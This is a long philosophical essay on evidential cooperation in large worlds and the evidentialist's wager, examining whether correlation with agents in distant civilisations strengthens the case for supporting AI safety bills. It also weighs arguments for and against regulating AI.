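As q falls from 10% to 1%, the gain falls about a hundredfold. A player who thinks the other type is rare expects less help from it and should also do less for it. Treutlein found that gains shrink more slowly when returns diminish faster, such as when value rises with the logarithm of resources.

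Treutlein argues that doubts about whether other players reason similarly can go into the same probabilities. One can therefore read q as the share of correlated agents whose values differ from one's own. Critics of ECL dispute this share.

The model does not show that people on Earth are correlated with anyone. Treutlein uses a dependency equilibrium, which is a set of beliefs about what everyone will do under which each player's act has the highest expected value, given that she does it. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma can meet this condition, and Treutlein proves that any outcome that is better for everyone than the ordinary selfish equilibrium can too. Cooperation therefore makes sense under some consistent beliefs, but someone who wants to act on those beliefs still needs a reason to hold them.

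The players also have to settle on the same compromise without talking. Treutlein suggests they might all choose the Nash bargaining solution, a standard way to divide the gains from a deal. But sometimes a group of players could do better by compromising only among themselves, and it is unclear what anyone should expect if the larger compromise fails.

### Finnveden's rival factions

Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* gives a political example of what someone who accepts all this should do differently. Suppose you support faction A in a struggle for influence with faction B. You can work on winning the struggle or on something both factions want, such as reducing an uncontroversial risk of extinction. On a distant planet, a supporter of faction B may face the same choice. If you work on the shared goal, faction A loses a little influence here, but your choice is evidence that faction B's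 distant supporters are also giving up some influence to work on it. Both factions then benefit from the extra work.

A bill that reduces the risk of something everyone would consider a catastrophe is the kind of common good Finnveden has in mind. ECL would give less support to a bill whose main effect was to put one faction in charge of AI. But he doubts that ECL matters much for today's power struggles, because competition between AI companies, or between the United States and China, does not seem to him to be mainly a conflict over what the whole universe should be like.

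Finnveden considers ECL more relevant to people who agree about the importance of the distant future but disagree about whether to focus on creating good things or preventing suffering. If someone in one group helps the other, her choice is evidence about the choices of distant people. Finnveden guesses that it is at least 10% as much evidence about those with different values as about those who share hers, so each group should care at least 10% as much about the other's values as about its own. He calls his conclusions speculative, and the 10% figure is not based on any measurement.

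He would also be surprised if ECL recommended giving the values of evolved aliens more than half the weight of our own. His best guess is that ECL makes it 1.5 to 10 times more valuable to influence how AI from Earth would treat alien civilisations. The state laws on frontier AI don't address how AI would treat them.

### Sharing values and trading favours

ECL depends on the claim that agents in other worlds who have different values from the supporter will promote her values if she promotes theirs. This is easy to confuse with the claim that people in other worlds who share her values will back good AI laws if she does.

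A woman on a distant planet who fears an AI disaster there might reason as the supporter on Earth does and write to her own legislator to protect her planet. The supporter would be glad to know this, because she cares about the people who live there, but neither woman would have done the other a favour.

In a trade, by contrast, the supporter might back a clause that required future AI systems to deal fairly with other civilisations, even though she cared little about this herself. She would do so because her choice is evidence that distant agents who do care about it will do something for her values in return.

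The argument for supporting a bill assumes only that the bill's supporter values good laws in other worlds, and that her choice is evidence that people there who share her values will choose the same way. She does not need to know what aliens value or work out a fair compromise with them. The result that agents of the same type cannot trade with each other is not an objection, because she isn't trying to trade.

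ECL could strengthen the case for the bill if agents with different values want Earth to control its AI, perhaps because an uncontrolled one might eventually harm them. But it could also weaken the case. Finnveden notes that if something other than AI wipes out humanity, aliens may settle some of the space that humans would have used, so ECL makes preventing that kind of extinction slightly less important. He thinks ECL might also make preventing an AI takeover less important, because it may give people some reason to care about what such an AI would value. He doubts that this greatly reduces the value of AI safety work, but supporters of the bill can't assume that agents with other values would favour it.

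If she relies on people who share her values, what they give up by supporting a bill becomes a problem again. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* sets aside a person's exact copies, on the grounds that they have the same values and so her influence on them doesn't change what she should do. If she gives up more by supporting a bill than her support achieves in one world, the same is true in a thousand identical worlds.

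In the invented example, the 1,000 units of evidence about other worlds would correspond to 100 letters as effective as hers. As with similar letters on Earth, the writers would lose free time worth ten times the benefit. The supporter can ignore that loss only if she cares about strangers' safety but not about their free time.

Her choice whether to write a letter that will probably achieve nothing is poor evidence about what people with more influence will do. If just one of the 100 were a legislator whose support had an expected value of 50,000, and her choice were good evidence of his, the net benefit would easily be positive. But a legislator in that position has an excellent reason to support the bill without thinking about other worlds.

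### An afternoon as a private good

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes the case in which costs are private and benefits are shared. Forethought, a research organisation studying how advanced AI could affect the future, uses "moral public good" to mean something, such as less poverty in distant countries, that many people want for moral reasons. Its examples include reducing the risk of human extinction, which many supporters of AI safety laws also want.

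In its main example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill hers with simulations of herself, which nobody else values, or with "consensium", which everyone values. She values simulations of herself a thousand times as much as the same amount of consensium. Acting alone, each person chooses the simulations. If they all switch to consensium, each gets a million times as much of something she values a thousandth as much, so she is a thousand times better off.

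On Earth, each person would rather let the others pay for the consensium, which is why governments fund public goods through taxes. Under ECL, nobody can expect to keep her own money while similar people spend theirs. If she spends a dollar on simulations of herself, that is evidence that correlated agents elsewhere are spending on simulations of *themselves*, which she doesn't value unless they are her exact copies. If she spends it on consensium, that is evidence that they are all adding to something she does value. What matters is the ratio:

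(correlated agents who share her public values) / (correlated agents who share her private values)

Someone who values the private good a thousand times as much should switch when this ratio is above 1,000. Agents whose choices correlate only weakly with hers count for less, but there may be very many of them. At a correlation of 1%, for example, 100,000 agents count for as much as 1,000 perfectly correlated ones. Forethought suggests that a dollar could in effect buy more than 10^30 dollars' worth of consensium. Its authors disagree about the size of this multiplier because they have different views on how closely an agent's way of making decisions is tied to its private values.

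The supporter's free afternoon is a private good, and good AI laws are a public one. If many people in other worlds share her concern about AI and their choices are correlated with hers, the ratio could be very large. However, the calculation depends on her not valuing other people's private goods. That is plausible in Forethought's example, where imaginary galaxy owners place almost no value on simulations of strangers. But someone who cares about strangers' safety is less likely to place no value on their free afternoons.

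Forethought also points out that many people today seem to spend a fixed share of their resources on moral causes, however much good those resources do. A person like that would not give more after learning that correlated agents multiply her contribution. If she sets aside one afternoon a month for politics, she might still choose an AI bill over another cause on evidential grounds, but only if the correlation raised the value of supporting the bill more than the value of supporting the other cause.

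### Why correlated agents may share our values

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that people who accept a theory like EDT may have no reason to behave differently because of ECL. He thinks the same is true of early AI systems and probably of advanced superintelligences. In his model of decision-making, agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with other agents.

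Jim Buhler, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, sets out an argument in detail and says that DiGiovanni makes the same case better. (The "cause prio" of the title is a person's ranking of the problems she could work on.) In Buhler's version, the steps are:

1. ECL should change what a person does only if some correlated agents have different values, she can find out what those values are and how common they are, and she knows how to serve them.
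2. Two agents who accept the same decision theory do not necessarily make correlated choices. They must also process evidence in similar ways and have seen similar evidence.
3. Agents who are alike in all these respects are probably alike because they have similar genes, experiences or designs. It would be a remarkable coincidence if very different histories had produced the same way of thinking.
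4. Those genes, experiences and designs also shape what agents value.
5. So the agents whose choices are correlated with hers probably share her values, or else have values that she can't predict.
6. If she tries to serve other values, she is more likely to waste her effort than to gain from a trade, so she should pursue her own aims as before.

Buhler imagines Alice, who has just eaten lunch and must play a prisoner's dilemma. Her opponent could be a version of herself from before lunch, or a random alien who also believes in superrational cooperation. Her choice is surely better evidence of what the earlier Alice would choose than of what the alien would. Even the correlation with her earlier self might fail, because Alice's response to an argument can depend on her mood or on who presents it.

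Buhler also quotes Oesterheld's own account of the difficulty. We know so little about values in other worlds that we seem unable to decide whether ECL favours voting and lobbying for or against mass surveillance or the death penalty. Oesterheld thought that people could learn enough to make some progress. Buhler agrees that there may be some clues about what superrational agents value in general, but he doubts that the few whose choices are correlated with Alice's are typical.

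Finnveden gives a reason to doubt steps 3 to 5. The argument for helping people with different values is almost the same whatever one's own values are, so a person's response to it could be evidence about how everyone who considers it responds. But he also supports DiGiovanni's side by suggesting that someone making a particular decision may learn most about people who are especially similar to her, and that sharing her values may be part of being similar. He weighs these two considerations to reach his guess of "at least 10%".

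In the square-root example, if the two groups are equally numerous, a tenth as much evidence about the other group's choices gives a q of 1/11, and both groups gain only about 0.5% from cooperating. If people with other values are together a hundred times as numerous, q rises to 10/11 and a trade becomes much more attractive. So the two sides disagree about the number of agents with other values multiplied by how strongly their choices are correlated with ours.

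Buhler concedes that even a tiny proportion of correlated agents with other values could produce large gains if the total number of agents is enormous. That may be true of the total gain, but a person deciding how to use her time needs to know how much her behaviour should change. When q is 1%, the best compromise in the table devotes only one ten-thousandth of everyone's resources to the other type's values. Adding more agents in the same proportions does not raise that share.

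DiGiovanni's conclusion weakens the argument for AI legislation much less than it weakens ECL. If the agents correlated with a supporter mostly share her values, they probably also want good AI laws, and her argument relies on agents like these. Buhler's point about lunch is a more serious problem for the argument, because a change of mood could also weaken the supporter's correlation with agents who share her values.

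Buhler treats correlation as all or nothing for simplicity, but moods would normally weaken it rather than remove it. Suppose two people would always make the same choice if they followed their reasons, and those reasons are equally likely to favour writing a letter or not. But half the time, each independently lets a mood decide, which amounts to tossing a coin. The probability that one writes, given that the other does, then falls from 100% to 62.5%. The evidential shift falls from 100 percentage points to 25, which is still enormous compared with the shift in the earlier invented example. The shift between a person on Earth and someone in another civilisation would start from a much lower figure, and nobody knows what it is.

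### What the supporter is choosing

Another reply to DiGiovanni is that people with different values may face the same choice if it is described abstractly enough. Readers debated a defence of this kind in the comments on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*. The defence has three premises: many agents will naturally think of committing, from now on, to benefit the combined values of everyone with whom they cooperate in this way; such a commitment is possible; and agents with very different values are in similar positions when they consider it. One agent's decision to commit could then be evidence about the decisions of all the others.

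The same problem of description arises with a letter about a bill. Nobody in another world can support SB 53 itself, so the supporter has to decide what would count as the same choice there. She could describe her act in at least three ways:

| What she is doing | Whose choices it might be evidence about | What those people would be doing |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting this bill | People considering a very similar bill for similar reasons | Backing a law much like hers |
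| Supporting sensible AI regulation | People deciding whether to help regulate AI | Backing laws they consider sensible, some of which are bad |
| Following evidential reasoning | People who find EDT persuasive | Whatever EDT recommends to them, which may have nothing to do with AI |

If a supporter of an AI safety law describes her act more broadly, the description covers more people, but she can be less sure that those people are doing anything she wants. It could even cover her opponents. If she calls her act "standing up for my political convictions", it may be evidence that people who oppose AI laws are standing up for theirs.

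She can't choose whichever description of her act gives the best result. Under EDT, the news value of an act depends on everything she would learn by doing it. If she writes the letter after reading about EDT, she learns that she has supported this bill, supported AI regulation and followed evidential reasoning. She has to judge what these facts together indicate about other worlds.

She also has to describe the alternative correctly. Suppose again that conditions everywhere are either favourable or unfavourable to AI regulation, each with probability 1/2. The chance that she acts to support AI regulation is 60% in favourable conditions and 40% in unfavourable ones. If she acts, she is equally likely to write a letter about this bill or donate to a different campaign for AI laws.

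| What she learns about herself | Probability of favourable conditions |
|---|---|
| She writes the letter | 60% |
| She does not write the letter | 47% |
| She does something to support AI regulation | 60% |
| She does nothing to support AI regulation | 40% |

The difference between writing the letter and not writing it is 13 percentage points, while the difference between supporting AI regulation and doing nothing is 20. The first figure is lower because she might donate if she does not write. If she has already ruled out donating, not writing means doing nothing, and the difference for the letter is also 20 points. Using the 20-point figure while still considering a donation would exaggerate the evidence for writing.

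Acting on the abstract commitment raises a problem. Suppose the supporter resolved last year to benefit a wide range of values, and today she can back a clause that serves other people's values but works somewhat against her own. One objection in the debate was that she now faces a concrete decision. If she knows that last year's resolution has not settled what she will do, backing the clause is evidence about other people facing a choice like today's, but no longer about everyone who considered such a resolution, because knowing how she came to decide would screen off the wider evidence.

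She could try to change herself so that the resolution does settle it, perhaps by spending time among people with other values. But the more specific her plan for changing herself, the fewer distant agents are likely to be considering the same one. Similarly, a promise to support every sensible AI law might be evidence about a wide range of people, while a letter about a bill she happened to read about is evidence about far fewer.

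### Quantum branches

Forethought includes the branches of many-worlds quantum mechanics among the places where correlated agents might live. If those branches exist, one that separated from ours last week contains someone with the supporter's genes, memories and values. Few people's choices, if any, would be more strongly correlated with the supporter's.

How much she could infer about AI in those branches depends on how much they differ. David Matolcsi and Nate Soares, who both write about the risks of AI, have debated how widely success and failure vary between branches. Someone who says that humanity has an even chance of handling AI well could mean that it will do so in about half of the branches that follow from the present, or that almost all of them will turn out the same way, but we don't know which. If the outcome is already settled almost everywhere, her near-copies' support will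 have very little effect, however closely their choices match hers.

The same applies to a bill. Suppose that her one in ten million chance of being pivotal comes entirely from differences between branches. If she and her near-copies all write, their letters change the result in one branch out of every ten million. The law is worth a hundred million units in that branch, so the average gain is 10 units per branch, while each letter takes time worth 100 units. If she values her near-copies' time equally with her own, the correlation gives her no additional reason to write.

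## How much evidence about other worlds should weigh

Even if a choice on Earth is evidence about choices in distant civilisations, a supporter might doubt EDT, and so doubt that she should act on that evidence. More decision theorists favour CDT than EDT. But there is an argument that an altruist should usually follow EDT even if she thinks it is probably false.

### The evidentialist's wager

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, base this argument on three premises:

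1. Informed people disagree about EDT and CDT, so nobody should be nearly certain that CDT is right.
2. Correlated agents elsewhere raise the stakes under EDT and leave them unchanged under CDT.
3. Someone who is unsure which theory is right should hedge. If much more is at stake under one theory, and her confidence in the two is not too different, she should do what that theory recommends.

Their main example is a medical version of Newcomb's problem. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a predictor forecast that the player would take only box B, and is empty if it forecast that she would take both. Each dose saves a life, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Under EDT, taking box B alone is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives, and taking both is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1 lives, so taking only box B is better by 8.8 lives. Under CDT, taking both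 is better by exactly one life.

Now suppose that the player has a credence (a degree of confidence) of only 1% in EDT and 99% in CDT. If she multiplies each theory's stakes by her credence in it, she gets:

- For taking one box: 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088
- For taking both boxes: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

She should take both. But if other people elsewhere face the same problem and choose as she does, her taking one box is evidence that each of them will also save 8.8 more lives. This adds to the first sum but not to the second, since she can't affect what those people do. The first sum has to grow by a factor of 11.25 to equal the second, so eleven perfect copies of her would be enough. If her choice raised the probability of each person's taking one box by only one percentage point, it would take about 1,025 people.

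MacAskill and colleagues think there will be far more correlated agents than that, citing Bostrom's estimate that Earth could sustain 10^16 future lives of normal length. Those people would live in our own future, but the same arithmetic applies to the distant civilisations that the argument for supporting a bill relies on.

In the invented AI bill example, supporting the bill was worth −90 under CDT and 910 under EDT. A supporter who hedges in this way should support the bill if her credence in EDT is above 9%, because at 9% the weighted gain under EDT (0.09 × 910) equals the weighted loss under CDT (0.91 × 90).

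In the medical example, however, everyone has their own predictor, so each person who takes one box will probably save ten lives. Letter-writers have no predictor, and an altruist also counts what they give up to write. The 1,000 units of evidence in the example must therefore be what remains after subtracting everything that people in other worlds give up for their laws. If nothing remained, she should stay at home under both theories, and the wager would have no disagreement to resolve.

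### One scale of value for both theories

The wager treats a life saved under EDT as equal in value to a life saved under CDT. MacAskill and colleagues defend this on the grounds that a decision theory doesn't determine what someone should value. EDT and CDT combine the same values with different probabilities, so an altruist can use one scale for both.

They consider the objection that this unfairly favours EDT. A similar problem arises between the total view, which values a population by adding up everyone's welfare, and the average view, which takes the average. Suppose we put the two views on a common scale by making them agree about a world with one person. In a world of a billion people, giving everyone one more unit of welfare would then count a billion times as much on the total view as on the average view, and the total view would outweigh the average view in almost every disagreement.

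They reply that correlations can also lower the stakes under EDT. They imagine a player choosing between boxes of money for charity, one that certainly holds $10,000 and another that may hold $20,000. Her evil twin faces the same choice with half the money, always chooses as she does, and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes her good work. If the predictor is 99% reliable, she has $10,000 at stake under CDT. Under EDT, she has $4,800 at stake, compared with $9,600 without the twin.

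So EDT does not win automatically. But MacAskill and colleagues think such cases are rare, because with a great many correlated agents, it would be a striking coincidence if the good and bad ones nearly cancelled out. If most of the others chose the opposite of what she did, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, and the stakes under EDT would still be enormous.

That is true of the actual numbers, but EDT uses the player's own probabilities. If she thinks it equally likely that a million agents match her choice or that a million do the opposite, her choice gives her no evidence on balance about how many lives they will save, even though one of these must be true. She needs some reason to expect more agents to match her choice than to do the opposite. MacAskill and colleagues argue by induction that she should expect more agents to be like her than unlike her, unless she has reason to think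 she is special.

One could also reject the common scale and give equally credible theories equal influence, however high the stakes are under each. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, examines this method for uncertainty between moral theories. He imagines someone torn between Peter Singer's very demanding view of our duties to the poor and Dudeism, a religion based on a film character that teaches taking it easy. Equal influence would give bowling, as a Dudeist pastime, as much claim on her time as saving lives. With only two theories and two options, the method means following whichever theory one finds more credible, so the number of correlated agents makes no difference.

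### Whether to hedge

MacAskill and colleagues defend hedging with a case in which the options are equally good under one of the two theories. Box A is certainly empty, and box B holds $1,000,000 if a 99% reliable predictor forecast that the player would take it alone. Under CDT, taking B alone is exactly as good as taking both, because an empty box adds nothing. Under EDT, taking B alone is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $10,000. Someone with 90% credence in CDT loses nothing under CDT by taking B alone, and it seems obvious that she should. Yet if she ought to do whatever is right under the true theory, and CDT is true, she has no reason to prefer taking B alone.

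They also ran an experiment with other researchers and found that participants facing Newcomb's problem were more likely to take one box when more was at stake under EDT. This could mean that people hedge without realising it, though it doesn't show that they are right to.

The most serious difficulty is a regress. If a person is unsure which decision theory is right, she is probably also unsure how to handle that uncertainty. She might hedge, or she might follow My Favourite Theory, the rule of acting on whichever theory she finds most credible. To choose between these rules she would need another theory, about which she could also be unsure, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume that it has some solution. They therefore conclude only that if people should hedge, altruists should generally do what EDT recommends.

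### How much strangers count

The wager also requires altruism. A player who cared only about the lives saved by her own boxes would have 8.8 lives at stake under EDT and one under CDT, no matter how many people elsewhere made the same choice. She should take one box only if her credence in EDT was above about 10%.

Many people care about distant strangers, but less than about people nearby. If the player gave each distant life a thousandth of the weight of a local one, she would need about a million weakly correlated agents instead of 1,025. Someone who cares a little about strangers can still accept the wager if the universe is large enough, so partiality is a reason to refuse it only when distant lives get very little weight.

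Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, argues that on any plausible moral theory, an event far away in space or time counts for as much as one nearby. But a supporter deciding how to spend a free afternoon may not be trying to be impartial, and EDT does not require her to be.

### When a tiny credence decides everything

The more valuable good laws in other worlds are, the less credence in EDT the wager requires. The other numbers in the table, including the evidential shift of one in a million, come from the invented example.

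| Value of good laws in other worlds | Value of the evidence under EDT | Credence in EDT needed to support the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 10^12 | 1 million | 0.009% |
| 10^15 | 1 billion | 0.000009% |

In the last row, someone who is almost certain that EDT is false should still follow it. Philosophers call a way of making decisions "fanatical" if a tiny probability of a large enough payoff can outweigh everything else. The usual example is Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to do an astronomical amount of good in return. He is almost certainly lying, but if he promises enough, the expected value of handing it over exceeds the value of keeping it.

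Baker argues that hedging between moral theories by expected value has the same flaw, since a theory can determine the choice just by assigning high enough stakes to it. The wager hedges between decision theories in the same way.

MacAskill and colleagues mainly answer with their first premise, that a reasonable credence in EDT is not tiny because intelligent and well-informed people accept it. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* agrees that the mugging objection is valid against someone who is very confident of CDT and follows EDT only because of the stakes, but denies that anyone should be so confident. MacAskill also argues, in a book with Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, that fanaticism is already a problem for uncertainty about facts, and that the best solution there will probably work for uncertainty about theories too. Baker doubts this. One solution is to cap how valuable anything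 can be, but a person unsure about ethics will give some credence to theories with no cap.

The evidential shift is small, as is the credence in EDT, and *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* distinguishes two ways the shift could be small. Suppose there are a billion civilisations and the shift for each is one in a million. If their outcomes are fairly independent, her support is evidence that about 1,000 more of them have good laws, and she can be confident that the number is not zero. But the shift could instead come from a one in a million chance that her choice is matched everywhere and a near certainty that it is matched nowhere. The expected number is 1,000 in both cases, but only the second resembles the mugging.

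The second possibility is hard to rule out for AI laws. Her doubts about whether people in other worlds reason as she does are mostly doubts about how minds work in general, so if she is wrong about one distant civilisation, she may well be wrong about all of them.

Some philosophers think we should accept fanaticism because the alternatives are worse. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that someone who avoids it must sometimes let her choices depend on remote events that she can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, concludes that the intuitions against fanaticism can't be defended in full generality. If they are right, the low thresholds in the table are no objection to the wager, but the supporter would have to treat other tiny chances of huge payoffs the same way, including some that count against the bill.

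### If the universe is infinite

In an infinite universe, the total amount of value may be the same whatever anyone does. *Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom 2011) explains why this is a problem for any moral theory that adds up good and bad. If there are infinitely many happy and unhappy people, the universe contains infinite amounts of good and bad. One person can add only a finite amount, which doesn't change an infinite total, so under such a theory every act would be equally good.

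Under EDT, one person's choice can be evidence about infinitely many others, but the total number of lives saved then can't show which choice is better. In the standard arithmetic of infinite quantities, the total is the same whether infinitely many people save ten lives each or one life each.

MacAskill and colleagues suggest comparing acts by the expected value within a growing sphere centred on the player. If, beyond a certain size, the sphere always contains more expected value given one act than given another, that act is better. Once the sphere is large enough to hold 1,000 perfect copies of the player, they save 10,000 lives if they all find ten doses and 1,000 if they all find one. With a million copies, the figures are ten million and one million. The total with ten doses stays larger as the sphere grows, so taking one box is better under EDT.

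The same rule prevents paralysis under CDT, since a letter's effect on a bill lies inside every sphere that includes Earth. But as the sphere grows, the stakes under EDT increase without limit while those under CDT stay the same. So if the player has any credence in EDT above zero, EDT determines the choice once the sphere is large enough. MacAskill and colleagues accept this. It brings back the problem of fanaticism in a form that their first premise can't resolve, because a credence of one in a trillion would be as decisive as a credence of 10%.

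The rule has another problem. Suppose we rearrange the people in one of these infinite worlds so that those saved by anti-correlated agents are closer to the player than those saved by correlated ones. Everyone is as well off as before, but the rule can give the opposite result. It therefore conflicts with the Pareto principle, which implies that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same people and each person is equally well off in both. The philosopher Amanda Askell has shown that anyone who keeps this principle, along with some other plausible assumptions, must accept that many infinite worlds can't be compared. MacAskill and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion about infinite worlds to people who want to avoid widespread incomparability.

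*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* mentions two other proposals. One represents infinite totals with hyperreals, a kind of number that can show that one infinite total is larger than another. The other gives some places less weight so that the total is finite. The page describes infinite ethics as everyone's problem, which is fair, but it is more pressing for people whose argument depends on a very large universe. Treutlein avoided the problem by modelling a finite number of agents, but acknowledged that a universe large enough for evidential cooperation is most likely infinite.

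### Risk in a large universe

A letter to a legislator is a gamble that will almost certainly achieve nothing. Some people are averse to such gambles even when the expected gain outweighs the effort. Wilkinson argues that an evidentialist can't be risk-averse in this way when making moral decisions.

In one of his examples, a person can save one life for certain or spin a roulette wheel with 37 numbers. If the wheel lands on 0, she saves 38 people, and otherwise she saves nobody. The wheel saves slightly more people on average (38/37, or about 1.03), but a risk-averse person may prefer to save one for certain. The argument against her preference runs as follows:

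1. The universe contains a great many people who face similar choices and whose choices are correlated with hers.
2. Under EDT, she should therefore compare the outcome if many people spin the wheel with the outcome if many people choose the safe option.
3. Lives saved far away count as much as lives saved here, and their value adds up.
4. If enough people spin independent wheels, they will almost certainly save more lives in total than if they had all chosen the safe option.
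5. Even a risk-averse person prefers an option that is almost certain to do more good.

The fourth step depends on the number of people:

| People making the same choice | Chance that spinning saves more lives in total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 10,000 | about 66% |
| 100,000 | about 92% |
| 1,000,000 | more than 99.999% |

For any finite number of people, someone who is risk-averse enough can still prefer the safe option. Wilkinson argues that nobody can if the number is infinite, because spinning is then certain to turn out better by a rule much like the growing sphere. He thinks even a one in a thousand chance of infinitely many correlated agents would be enough to rule out the safe option, unless a person's attitude to risk were very extreme. He leaves readers to decide what to conclude, and those who find risk neutrality absurd can treat the result as an argument against EDT.

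This matters for a supporter whose letter is worthwhile on average. Suppose she has a two in a million chance of deciding whether a law worth a hundred million units passes, so that her letter has an expected gain of 200 units and takes an afternoon she values at 100. A risk-averse follower of CDT might refuse to write because the letter has a 99.9998% chance of achieving nothing. A follower of EDT would also consider people in her position in other worlds. If there were a billion of them and all wrote, they would secure about 2,000 laws, give or take a hundred. Those laws would be worth about 200 billion units and the afternoons 100 billion, with hardly any risk of a loss. Wilkinson's argument removes an objection to good gambles like this one, but it doesn't justify a letter that loses on average, such as one with only the one in ten million chance of the invented example.

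### When everyone makes the same mistake

The billion letters are a safe choice only if the laws are good. AI laws may have similar effects on different planets, unlike roulette spins, whose results are independent.

Wilkinson argues that averaging still works when outcomes depend on each other, if the dependence fades to nothing with distance. Such fading seems plausible for whether one letter sways one legislator, but less so for whether regulation makes AI safer. A comment on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* points out that correlated agents will tend to have the same biases, and that the difficulty of making AI safe is probably similar throughout the universe. Averaging over many worlds removes only the risks that differ between them.

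Suppose a supporter thinks a law like hers has a 60% chance of doing good and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, and that a million worlds adopt one. If each world's result is independent, about 600,000 laws will do good and 400,000 will do harm, so she can be almost certain of a net gain equal to about 200,000 good laws. If one fact about AI determines the result in every world, there is a 60% chance that all million laws do good and a 40% chance that they all do harm. The expected gain is the same in both cases, but in the second she has the same 40% chance of a net loss as she would with only one world, and the loss would be a million times as large.

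In arguments about correlated agents, the correlation tends to multiply the effects of a choice without showing whether they are good. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) describes an altruistic philosopher who bets that the universe is very large. If he is right, a vast number of other philosophers are making the same bet, and their combined profits and losses are vast too. Correlation multiplies the effects of a bill in the same way, so a supporter can't use it to judge whether those effects are good.

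### Does regulating AI help?

People who have thought carefully about AI disagree about this. The 2023 essay *We're not ready* starts from a strong presumption that technological progress is good and that people worry about it too much. It makes an exception for AI, which could change the world faster and more radically than anything before it, and puts the risk of a world run by misaligned AI above 10% if developers build very advanced systems soon. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) address the complaint that lawmakers don't yet know enough to act. They value evidence highly but argue that lawmakers who demand too much of it before regulating will systematically neglect some risks. They propose 15 regulatory goals to help governments identify and study the dangers.

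Opponents of strong regulation have several arguments:

- Researchers don't seem close to a dramatic improvement in their ability to control AI, so a "pause" could last for a very long time.
- The cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has been falling roughly tenfold a year. Rules that now cover a few companies would soon have to cover many more companies and countries, and enforcing them might take something like a world government.
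- There is no clear line between AI and other software, and regulators tend to expand their reach.
- Regulation works best when it responds to specific harms in a stable industry. It works badly when it responds to vague fears about a technology that is changing quickly.
- People mostly learn to control things by building them and watching what goes wrong, so keeping powerful AI from existing would also keep them from learning how to control it.

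These opponents can accept that a serious enough danger would justify an unreliable remedy, so much of the dispute is about how likely AI is to escape human control and how bad that would be.

The arguments apply much more to some laws than to others. SB 53 and the RAISE Act fall far short of global control of computing. The incident reports they require could supply the evidence that Casper and colleagues want, as well as the specific examples that opponents consider the best basis for regulation. But an opponent could cite New York's new oversight office and the proposed RAISE Act 2.0 as signs that regulation is already expanding.

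Someone who has weighed these arguments might end up 60% confident that a bill would do good and 40% confident that it would do equal harm. Her expected gain is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, or one fifth of what it would be if she were certain. In the invented example, her support was worth 1,010 units before its cost. If harm here would mean equal harm elsewhere, the uncertainty reduces the causal and evidential parts of that figure alike:

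| Chance that the bill does good | Value of support under EDT before its cost | After its cost of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,010 | 910 |
| 60% | 202 | 102 |
| 55% | 101 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 | −100 |
| 40% | −202 | −302 |

At 60%, EDT still favours supporting the bill, but the wager is much weaker. Her support is now worth 102 under EDT and −98 under CDT, so she needs a credence in EDT above 49%, up from 9%. If the possible harm were 1.5 times the possible benefit, the expected gain would disappear.

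An opponent who puts the chance of benefit at 40% can use the same figures. If his letter against the bill has the same chance of being decisive, and is equally strong evidence that people like him are blocking such laws elsewhere, it is worth 102 units to him under EDT. The supporter and the opponent each have a reason to act that depends entirely on an opinion about AI regulation that the other rejects.

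Both of them also have a reason to check that opinion first. If the supporter studied the bill and her confidence rose from 60% to 70%, the expected gain from her letter would double. If it fell to 50%, the letter would have no expected gain, and she could save an afternoon by not writing it. Under EDT, her decision to study the bill is some evidence that similar people elsewhere are studying theirs, and some of them may find a mistake before they act on it.

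## What causal decision theorists object, and the replies

Causal decision theorists reject EDT, which is premise 5 of the argument for supporting a bill. They developed most of their objections in the 1970s and 1980s with Newcomb's problem in mind. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 31% of respondents favoured taking both boxes in that problem, 21% favoured taking one, and 47% gave some other answer.

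### Other worlds stay as they are

Distant civilisations have whatever AI laws they have, and a letter written in California can't give them another. In the invented example, writing costs the supporter 100 units and has an expected effect on the bill worth 10. Her prospects are therefore:

| | Good laws in other worlds | No good laws in other worlds |
|---|---|---|
| She writes | 999,999,910 | −90 |
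| She does not write | 1,000,000,000 | 0 |

In both columns she is 90 units better off if she does not write. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the same point about Newcomb's boxes with an example he takes from Gary Drescher. A friend who could see into the opaque box and wanted you to end up richer would tell you to take both boxes, whether the opaque one was full or empty. A friend who could see every distant planet, but knew no more than the supporter about the vote on Earth, would likewise advise her not to spend her afternoon writing. She knows this without asking him, and it seems perverse to ignore someone who wants what she wants and knows more.

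Carlsmith nevertheless thinks CDT is wrong, because of a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins. The players are a deterministic AI system and a perfect copy of it, so the same inputs always lead to the same choice. They are far apart, in identical simulated rooms. Each can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself, and each cares only about how much money it gets.

CDT recommends taking the thousand. If the AI is 99% sure that its copy will do so, the causal value of sending the million is $10,000 and the causal value of taking the thousand is $11,000. But the AI and its copy must make the same choice, so the AI will get a million if it sends the million and only a thousand if it takes the thousand. Carlsmith objects that $10,000 is the wrong amount to expect from sending. If the AI followed the advice of a friend who could see its copy, the AI and the copy would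 each end up with a thousand dollars.

This does not persuade every causal decision theorist. Lewis, for example, would still have taken the thousand. But many people who would take both of Newcomb's boxes find it much harder to accept that the twins should leave each other with almost nothing.

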